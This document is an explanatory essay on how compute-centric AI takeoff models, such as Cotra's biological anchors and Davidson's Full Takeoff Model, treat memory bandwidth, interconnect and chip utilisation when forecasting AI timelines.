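# How compute-centric takeoff models treat memory bandwidth and interconnect

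## What a count of arithmetic operations leaves out

A compute-centric takeoff model uses the amount of computation developers can buy to forecast how quickly AI will go from doing part of human work to doing all of it. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Three prominent models take this approach. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, from 2020, estimates when a training run could become large enough to produce AI that transforms the economy. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model extends that work to the speed of the transition, measured as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places a similar account of AI development inside a model of the whole economy.

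The reasoning runs through effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" here means the quality of the training algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. Training with more effective compute produces an AI system that can perform a larger share of the tasks people do. In the two later models, Davidson's and *GATE* (2025), this automation raises economic output, which leaves more to invest in compute. In Davidson's model, it also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Compute also matters after training, because automating a task across the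 economy takes enough chips to run the copies of the AI needed to replace the people now doing it.

Hardware quality appears in Davidson's formula for effective compute only as FLOP per dollar. If a new chip calculates twice as fast at the same price, FLOP per dollar doubles and so does effective compute, even if data reaches the chip no faster. The actual speedup depends on the workload.

### Fetching and exchanging data

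Training or running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Besides doing the multiplications, the hardware has to fetch the numbers from memory and, when a model is too big for one chip, pass intermediate results between chips.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre processor, performs at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Nvidia lists twice that rate, 1,979 trillion, but the chip reaches it only on matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern. Its memory holds 80 gigabytes and supplies 3.35 terabytes per second. Links to the other chips in the same server carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a reference table from a semiconductor research firm. The network between servers carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second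 for each chip, so the chip's memory bandwidth is 67 times its network bandwidth.

These figures all measure bandwidth, the number of bytes transferred per second once a transfer is under way. Latency is the delay before the data arrives, and it can differ greatly between two devices of equal bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a stack of the memory that sits beside current AI chips with a proposed stack of flash. Both supply 1,638 gigabytes per second, but a read takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds from the conventional stack and thousands of nanoseconds from the flash. The difference hardly affects a program that streams one large block of data, but it can dominate the running time of a program that makes many small requests and needs each answer before making the next.

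Bandwidth is also easier to improve than latency, the delay before the first byte arrives. HBM4, the newest generation of stacked memory, moves more data than its predecessor because it has twice as many pins, although each pin runs slightly slower. The extra pins do not reduce latency.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

A chip can usually calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace. Williams, Waterman and Patterson built a simple performance model on this fact in *Roofline* (2008), and engineers still use it to work out what limits a program. In terms of time, the rule is:

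running time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

If the two activities do not overlap, the total time is the sum of their times, which is at most twice the longer one. The rule therefore gives a lower bound that good engineering can often approach.

Which term is larger depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a computation performs per byte it moves. Arithmetic is the limit when intensity exceeds the chip's ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth, called the balance point. For the H100 and its memory, the balance point is 989 trillion FLOP/s divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 FLOP per byte. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so the chip must perform about 590 operations per number fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. Below the balance point, speed equals bandwidth times intensity, so raising the chip's peak FLOP/s does not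 make the computation faster. The roofline model is named after the shape of its graph of speed against intensity, which climbs in a straight line and then goes flat at the chip's peak.

The same division works for the links between chips, where the bytes are those that a chip has to exchange with others:

| Path on an H100 | Bandwidth | Balance point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and its own memory | 3.35 TB/s | about 295 FLOP per byte |
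| Chips within a server | 450 GB/s | about 2,200 FLOP per byte |
| Chips in different servers | 50 GB/s | about 19,800 FLOP per byte |

Either memory bandwidth or arithmetic can limit the speed of a language model layer, depending on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the chip processes at once. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 learned parameters, or weights, occupies 134 megabytes in 16-bit format, and an H100 needs about 40 microseconds to read it from memory. Applying it to one token takes 134 million operations, which the chip could finish in 0.14 microseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. But once the chip has read the weights, it can apply them to many tokens. With about 295 tokens, the arithmetic also takes 40 microseconds, matching the memory time if we ignore the much smaller traffic for the tokens' own data.

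Jacob Austin and colleagues derive the general result in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of their 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. To multiply a batch of B tokens by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns, a chip performs 2BDF operations and moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes. When B is much smaller than D and F, the 2DF term accounts for most of the bytes, so the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte) is roughly B, the batch size. For a smaller layer, NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives an intensity of 315 FLOP per byte at a batch size of 512 and 1 FLOP per byte at a batch size of one.

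Training and use put different demands on the same chip because they differ in how many tokens the chip processes at each step. Training processes whole documents at once, so a run with 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens on 128 chips has about 16,000 tokens per chip in every step. In decoding, a language model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chip processes only one new token per request at each step. Ma and Patterson class decoding as memory bound for that reason, though serving many requests together helps.

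Increasing the batch size does not always make arithmetic the limit. *All About Rooflines* also works through a multiplication that two chips share, each handling half of the D dimension and then sending its partial sums to the other. Doubling the batch doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic between the chips. On Google chips that perform 197 trillion FLOP/s and exchange 45 gigabytes per second in each direction, arithmetic becomes the limit only when D exceeds 8,755, whatever the batch size. Below that threshold, making arithmetic the limit requires a wider matrix, which means changing the model or how it is divided.

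Williams and colleagues gave an example of arithmetic improving while memory bandwidth stayed the same. AMD's four-core Opteron X4 processor had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s of the two-core X2, but it fitted the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. The balance point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and a program with an intensity of 1 could gain nothing from the faster arithmetic. If the two processors had similar prices, an index of FLOP per dollar would still have risen sharply.

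The roofline is a first approximation, and its main omission is latency. A chip needs enough independent work to stay busy, as well as enough operations per byte. NVIDIA's guide describes a single thread, one sequence of instructions, that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. The thread would leave nearly the whole processor idle, because each instruction waits for the one before it and there is no other work to run in the meantime. Under the roofline, its 1,000 FLOP per byte would make arithmetic the only limit.

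### Utilisation

Engineers summarise all these losses as utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. For a training run, they usually multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations the model requires per token, then divide by the hardware's peak. The model requires about six operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition to make its prediction, and about four more to compute the correction. Because this calculation counts only operations the model needs, a chip can look fully occupied while its utilisation is low. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that this happens when memory is the bottleneck.

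Large distributed training runs typically reach 30–50% utilization, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's notes on how it fills its database of AI models. Some runs fall outside that range. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 56% on only 128 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

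Training leaves half or more of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused, even with thousands of tokens per chip. One reason is that chips must also run small operations between the big matrix multiplications. NVIDIA puts one of these, normalisation, at under 10 FLOP per byte, far below the balance point of any recent AI chip. Communication takes up more time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates its overhead at 10–15% with 64 chips, and adds 15–25% of idle time when engineers split a model into four successive stages, because some stages have nothing to do at the start and end of a batch. Some of the shortfall has little to do with data movement. *How To Scale Your Model* observes that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their advertised peak. A utilisation figure alone therefore doesn't show how much capacity is lost to slow memory or slow links.

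Data movement enters a count of FLOP through utilisation. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer reported about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 0.3, which includes all the effects of memory and networks on the run, and arrives at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Low utilisation does not by itself change the forecast growth rate. If utilisation is 35% both today and in ten years, useful arithmetic per dollar is lower throughout but grows as fast as peak FLOP per dollar. Falling utilisation does slow growth. If it drops from 40% to 20% while peak FLOP per dollar doubles, useful arithmetic per dollar stays the same.

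### What "keeping pace" has to mean

FLOP per dollar is safe to use as the only measure of hardware progress if memory bandwidth and interconnect (the links between chips) grow in proportion to FLOP/s, or if workloads adapt so that the mismatch matters little.

The stricter condition is that bandwidth grows in proportion to FLOP/s. Suppose a dollar buys ten times the FLOP/s and ten times the bandwidth, both to memory and between chips. Both terms in the roofline rule then fall tenfold, and so does the bound on every computation's running time, whatever its arithmetic intensity. The balance points do not change. A forecaster can then track only FLOP without losing accuracy, except for work limited by latency, which added bandwidth does not reduce.

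Hardware may not have met this condition. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. This gap raises the balance point, but it doesn't harm computations that were already well above it or that engineers can lift above it by enlarging the batch, choosing wider matrices, or storing the weights in fewer bytes. A Google TPU v5e chip needs a batch of 240 tokens, but only 120 if the weights are stored in 8 bits while the calculations stay in 16. This is the adaptation route, and how difficult it is depends on how much room is left for such changes. For instance, there may not be enough simultaneous requests to fill a larger batch.

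Whether more FLOP/s helps can also differ between training an AI system and running it. If the H100's successor had twice the FLOP/s but the same memory bandwidth, its balance point would be about 590 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth would still not limit a training step with 16,000 tokens per chip, but decoding for a few dozen users at a time would run no faster than on the H100.

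## Biological anchors: one price for hardware and one number for the brain

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model concerns training, where large batches make it easier to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. She uses the computing power of the human brain, in FLOP/s, to estimate how large a training run would need to be to produce transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution). She then uses a forecast of FLOP per dollar to estimate when someone could pay for that run.

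### From the brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and multiplies it by ten to allow for the shortcomings of human-designed networks. A transformative model would then need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a second of experience at human speed.

Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run from input to output), and she expects a model working at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

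The size of the training run follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the subjective time it takes to learn whether the model is doing well. K × P^α is the number of episodes of that length the model must learn from, and Cotra bases this term on how the data needs of existing models grow with their size. In a worked example, she sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. With those values, a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or two per parameter. If each lasts 8.8 subjective hours, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median training estimate for that horizon is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because she draws the inputs from wide probability distributions.

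The horizon is her largest source of uncertainty, so she splits the calculation into short, medium and long versions. She adds three other anchors and gives each of the six a probability:

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per episode | 10³¹ | 20% |
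| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per episode | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per episode | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, hours to decades per episode | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of the anchors implies. All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

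### When the run becomes affordable

Cotra estimates the date by multiplying the dollars a developer would spend by the FLOP each dollar buys, then adjusting for better algorithms. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) describes how she projects each of these three factors to grow exponentially and then level off. Spending can rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithmic progress halves the required computation every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

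Her hardware estimate starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which she calls optimistic even for a well-optimised run that year. It matches her figures for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She then assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100 near 10²⁴, 10 million times the 2020 figure.

In 2050, after twelve doublings, a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the US economy has grown by 3% a year, 1% of its GDP is about $500 billion, enough for 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms have halved the requirement every three years, each of those FLOP is equivalent to about 1,000 FLOP in 2020, for a total of 2 × 10³⁵. That is seven times the median for the medium horizon. The calculation includes no price for memory or networking.

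### What the utilisation discount covers

Cotra does allow for chips falling short of their peak, and according to Heim she assumes a utilisation of about one third. At that utilisation, an Nvidia V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, would perform 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so her 2020 figure corresponds to renting one for about $1.50 an hour.

Heim lists communication among the causes of low utilisation, so the utilisation discount includes the time that chips spend waiting for memory and for each other. But the forecast has no term for changes in utilisation. If utilisation fell tenfold between 2020 and 2050 because bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic throughput, useful FLOP per dollar would double every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, even if peak FLOP per dollar followed Cotra's forecast exactly.

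Whether that happens depends partly on why hardware gets cheaper. Cotra outlines how FLOP per dollar could improve about 144-fold in 20 years, through better chips and cheaper production once designs stabilise. Making the same chip more cheaply lowers the price of its arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links together, so the balance points don't change. A new design that mainly adds arithmetic units raises the balance points.

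Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were more pessimistic about hardware than Cotra. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the median superforecaster's answers imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years. One reason participants gave was that chip designers might shift their efforts to memory. Cotra did not discuss that possibility, according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, although she warned that her hardware forecast was unreliable after 2040.

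### Where 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes from

The usual source for the brain figure is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His main method is to count the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal between 0.1 and 2 times per second, for a total of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal and arrives at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

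10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed. Cotra used 10¹⁵ as her central value, and so did Davidson when he extended her framework.

Carlsmith estimates only how much arithmetic the computer must perform. He does not specify how much memory it needs or how fast data must move through it. His report briefly discusses what he calls the communication method, which uses the brain's internal bandwidth as evidence about its computational capacity.

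### Measuring the brain by its traffic

Five years earlier, the research group AI Impacts had tried to measure communication in the brain directly. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from Graph 500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they can search a huge random network of points and connections. The computer starts at one point and follows every connection outwards. Each step requires fetching data from an unpredictable place in memory or sending a message to another processor, with almost no arithmetic in between.

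A brain cannot run the benchmark, so AI Impacts treated each synapse as a connection and each signal through it as one traversal. Starting from 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, it estimated the brain's rate at 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, the fastest supercomputer on the list in late 2014, reached about 23 trillion.

The TEPS and FLOP estimates therefore both start from the same count of synaptic signals. Carlsmith multiplies it by the arithmetic each signal might require, while AI Impacts multiplies it by the price of delivering a signal. That price was $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS in 2015, which put brain-level communication at between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

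A footnote in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) prices the brain's arithmetic far lower than its communication, at about $10 an hour, because an Nvidia A100 supplied roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and rented for $1 an hour. The communication estimate is eight years older, and AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years. At that rate, the communication price would have fallen to between $47 and $1,700 an hour by 2023, still 5 to 170 times Davidson's figure.

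The dates differ too. AI Impacts expected brain-level TEPS to cost less than $100 an hour by some point between 2022 and 2029. Extending Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time backwards from Davidson's figure implies that brain-level arithmetic reached the same price around 2015.

AI Impacts was unsure of the growth rate it estimated and listed several simplifications. It ignored communication inside neurons, which would make the estimate too low. It also assumed that the layout of the network matters little, although a random network is probably a hard case for a computer. If more of the brain's connections are local, its traffic would be easier to reproduce than the benchmark suggests.

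### Does the anchor carry over to chips?

Brains and computers have very different ratios of arithmetic to communication. On Carlsmith's assumptions, the brain performs 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Sequoia's peak was about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 850 FLOP for every edge it could traverse. A machine like Sequoia, scaled to match the brain's TEPS, would have between 1.5 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is at least 15 times the usual estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match the brain's arithmetic, so most of the machine's arithmetic capacity would be idle.

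Cotra's hypothetical model raises a similar problem on current chips. In 16-bit format, its 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters occupy 600 terabytes. Suppose one copy runs at human speed on Nvidia H100s, with one forward pass per second:

| Requirement | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at one-third utilisation | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | about 30 |
| Reading every parameter once per second | 600 TB/s | about 180 |
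| Storing the parameters | 600 TB | 7,500 |

Based on FLOP alone, this copy would need 30 chips, but it needs 7,500 just to hold its parameters. The brain doesn't separate memory from arithmetic in the same way, because each synapse stores its own strength where the brain uses it. The gap between the two chip counts largely disappears if about 250 copies share the 7,500 chips, because one reading of the parameters can then serve all of them. The brain's FLOP/s is therefore a fair guide to hardware costs for a large population of identical workers, but a poor one for a single worker.

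The best defence of the anchor is that Cotra uses it to estimate the size of a training run, and training shares the parameters in this way, across thousands of tokens per chip. She also takes much less from biology than the name suggests, since she gets the ratio of FLOP to parameters and the relation between parameters and data from existing neural networks. If those networks needed far more arithmetic than brains do for the same tasks, we should see this in machine learning results so far. Cotra checked one implication of her assumptions, that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and thought it was not obviously wrong.

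Cotra's estimates are also very broad. The medians of her six anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of ten or a hundred in the cost of hardware doesn't invalidate the framework. In the 2050 example, effective compute grows by about 70% a year. Even if training cost 5 to 170 times as much, the full penalty implied by TEPS prices, that growth would make up the difference in only three to ten years. Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, defended the model on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

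This defence is weakest for the long-horizon anchor. If feedback arrives only after a subjective year, a model running at human speed would take a year to complete one episode. Cotra notes that such a model would have to perform thousands of forward passes per second, or training would take too long. Each pass would have to finish in under a millisecond on a network spread over thousands of chips. Adding chips does not necessarily make a pass faster, and her calculation uses the same price per FLOP whether the result is needed in a millisecond or a week.

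### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's best guess in 2020 was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities of it arriving by 2036 as 18% in the best guess, 2% with conservative inputs and 45% with aggressive ones. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that compared Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. She had come close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to multiply the value of each FLOP by about 1.3 a year, when the actual figure was 3. Together with longer training runs, which she had not modelled, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model,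 the predicted date for AI able to do all cognitive work moved to 2030.

Hardware performance per dollar has recently improved faster than Cotra expected. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023, with most of the gain coming as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But this does not show that the chips' memory and interconnect have kept up. Utilisation is a more direct test. Cotra's figure of one third is still within the 30–50% that large training runs typically achieve, though the 21% reported for the Beam model on newer B300 chips is below that range.

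Cotra expected transformative AI too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. A lag in bandwidth would have the opposite effect, making her dates too early by lowering utilisation. This effect would also be much smaller. A tenfold fall in utilisation over 30 years would reduce growth in effective compute by about 7% a year, while actual growth has been three times her forecast.

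## Davidson's takeoff model: hardware as FLOP per dollar

Cotra's model gives a date for transformative AI, while Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Growth rates therefore matter more than price levels in Davidson's model. If hardware costs ten times as much as expected but gets cheaper at the expected rate, Cotra's date moves by years, while the simplest version of Davidson's calculation gives the same takeoff time.

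Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. He counts AI as able to perform a task if adopting it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. He counts it as able to automate the task if there are also enough chips to run the copies of the AI. The starting point, 20% of cognitive tasks, corresponds to about $10 trillion a year of extra output, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of the model.

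### Distance divided by speed

The distance to cover is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform every cognitive task than AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Because effective compute is a product of three factors, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

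g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

These are continuous growth rates, which compound at every moment, so a rate of 40% adds 49% over a year.

The *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with a gap of six OOMs. The weaker AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AGI takes 10³⁶. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is Davidson's term for AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks.) Spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%. The time to cross the gap is then:

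ln(10⁶) ÷ 1.10 = 13.8 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 12.6 years

Over the 12.6 years, spending rises about 43-fold, while FLOP per dollar and software each improve about 150-fold. Hardware therefore accounts for 2.2 of the six orders of magnitude. Faster memory or better links between chips would shorten this period only by raising one of the three growth rates.

### Estimating the gap

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, but he thinks anything from about 1 to 8 is plausible. The evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* is indirect and mixed. Extrapolating the benchmark scores of GPT language models suggests they will master the easiest benchmarks 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson subtracts one or two OOMs because newer training methods use compute more efficiently, then adds two because real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, and ends up near 5.

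Human brains suggest a narrower gap. Davidson estimates that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If AI models followed the same pattern, one ten times larger would gain about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A larger model also needs more data, so training it would take about 100 times the compute, a gap of 2 OOMs. The gap could be narrower still if companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job, because AI might then take on a fifth of cognitive work only shortly before it could do everything. On the other hand, the last tasks may require training on episodes that last a month instead of ten seconds, which alone would add about 5 OOMs.

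David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed the model for Davidson, thinks these arguments underestimate the gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he points out that several of them only establish a minimum. The spread of human IQ, for example, leaves out how much better AI is at some kinds of task than at others. Davidson averages these minimums, but the largest one should count.

Davidson's best guess for the size of the gap also depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. His median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, ten times Cotra's figure for transformative AI. He would expect a gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude if 10³⁰ FLOP were enough, and 5 to 6 if AGI took 10³⁸ or more. The size of the gap depends on tasks and algorithms, so slow memory or slow interconnect would affect only how long it takes to cross.

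### Growth from human investment

Davidson expects investment to accelerate once governments and companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth. He splits spending on the largest training run into worldwide spending on chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. Worldwide spending would grow by about 22% a year. He bases this on the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

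For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

g(FLOP per dollar) = r × g(cumulative research spending)

The parameter r is the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles whenever cumulative spending on semiconductor research doubles. Davidson estimates it by dividing one historical growth rate by the other:

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
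|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson uses an r of 5.2, where r is the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles when cumulative research doubles. Doubling the total research ever done therefore makes FLOP per dollar about 37 times higher. The model lowers r by a constant amount for each tenfold improvement in FLOP per dollar, until r reaches zero at the physical limits of hardware.

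After the wake-up, annual research spending grows at 17% instead of about 5%. If cumulative spending grew that fast too, FLOP per dollar would grow at 88% and double every nine months. But cumulative spending includes decades of earlier research, so its growth takes more than ten years to reach the new rate.

Software follows the same equation with an r of 1.25. Data on image recognition suggested 2.5, and Davidson halved it because researchers working on AGI will not have such quick feedback on what works. When research spending grows at 25%, software improves at 31%.

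In the toy model in Open Philanthropy's summary, effective compute grows by a total of 0.7 OOMs a year while the largest training run uses a rising share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards. The average is about 0.5 OOMs a year, so closing a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years.

### Feedback from automation

The toy model assumes that nobody puts the new AI systems to work. The full model is a simulation in which the size of the largest training run determines the fraction of tasks that AI can perform, and AI then contributes to research and to the economy. For software research, the *Takeoff speeds report* explains the idea with a simplified formula:

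research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of tasks AI has automated. Research input depends only on human researchers when f is 0 and grows in proportion to compute when f is 1. More research improves software, which increases effective compute and so raises both f and C. Hardware research has a similar loop, and a third loop runs through GDP, since higher GDP funds more chips. In the simplified version, once AI has automated about a quarter of the tasks, it adds more to the growth of research than rising human investment does.

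In the full model, the tasks that humans still do also limit how much automation raises output. If AI automates half of all tasks, output rises between twofold and eightfold, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. Some tasks always require equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's rough guess is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

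Open Philanthropy's summary reports these times from 20% to 100% automation:

| Calculation | Years |
|---|---|
| Toy model | 8 |
| Full model without automation, best-guess inputs | about 12 |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Monte Carlo, 10th percentile | 0.8 |
| Monte Carlo, median | 2.9 |
| Monte Carlo, 90th percentile | 12.5 |

Without automation, takeoff is slower in the full model than in the toy model because the full model includes delays that the toy model omits, such as the time between designing a chip and producing it. The Monte Carlo analysis ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn randomly from Davidson's ranges. Its median is below five years partly because he rejected combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The analysis also accounts for the possibility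 that research may be easier to automate than other work. One passage of the summary gives the 90th percentile as about 11 years, not 12.5.

Davidson's own forecast has the same median, three years, but a wider range. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff will last less than 0.3 years, because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and a 10% chance that it will last more than 20 years, because of delays in development and deployment that the model omits.

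### Hardware quality

The first way data movement could affect the model is through FLOP per dollar. Davidson makes what he calls a "bold assumption" that all growth in the number of chips comes from spending and all improvement in the chips themselves comes from FLOP per dollar. He suggests that "FLOP per chip" might be a better name for this quantity. By this measure, a chip with twice the memory bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed is no better, although it could decode text for a single user almost twice as fast.

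The same limitation applies to the history from which he estimates r. According to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long-run figures for lifetime FLOP come from multiplying each chip's FLOP/s by a constant, assuming that chips last two years. An r calculated this way describes useful arithmetic only if utilisation stayed the same over the period. If utilisation fell, the true return on research was lower than the estimate.

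The research spending covers the semiconductor industry, including work on memory, but the output measure includes only arithmetic. If manufacturers moved researchers from arithmetic to memory because bandwidth had become the bottleneck, FLOP per dollar would grow more slowly and r would appear to fall, even if the new chips ran AI faster than they would have without the move.

Software does not make up for the omission, because Davidson defines software progress as getting the same result from fewer FLOP. A program that does the same multiplications with fewer trips to memory finishes sooner and costs less to run, but it uses just as many FLOP. It raises utilisation, which is not one of the three factors. Large training runs already reach 30–50% utilisation, so perfect data movement would add at most about half an OOM, but there is no such limit on how much could be lost if utilisation fell.

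Davidson wanted an outside view, so he extrapolated the historical relation between research and FLOP per dollar instead of modeling the chip's internals. He says that a detailed study of current hardware was beyond the report's scope. His model lowers r as hardware nears its physical limits, which makes the forecast more conservative and could offset some of the effect of lagging bandwidth, although he did not choose it for that purpose.

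Memory bandwidth and interconnect do not come up in the report's main sections on hardware, the appendices to those sections, or the two lists of limitations in Open Philanthropy's summary. The lists focus on training data, delays in deploying AI, the possibility of sudden jumps, and investors' incentives. One appendix acknowledges a related weakness, that the model does not separate the FLOP available for AI from the FLOP of all other computers.

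### How many chips one run can use

Links between chips matter most for the share of the world's computing power that a single training run can use. Davidson starts from an estimate by Drew Lohn, of the research centre CSET, who calculated what the world's hardware could do in a year of non-stop work at perfect utilisation. Lohn estimated about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for stand-alone graphics processors, and about 2 × 10²⁹ with the processors in phones and other devices included. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the lower figure for its median case.

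Davidson thinks one training run could realistically use up to 10% of this capacity, for instance by using 30% of the world's computing power for four months. The largest public run in mid-2022 had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so runs still had room to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. He expects only 1 to 2 orders of magnitude to remain by 2030, because training runs will grow faster than the supply of chips.

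This comparison somewhat overstates the room, because it measures the FLOP a real run performed against the FLOP chips could perform if they never waited for data. Using 30% of all hardware for a third of a year comes to exactly 10%, so the limit includes no allowance for idle arithmetic units. At 30–50% utilisation, the room shrinks by 0.3 to 0.5 OOMs, and it shrinks further if utilisation falls as engineers spread a run over many more chips.

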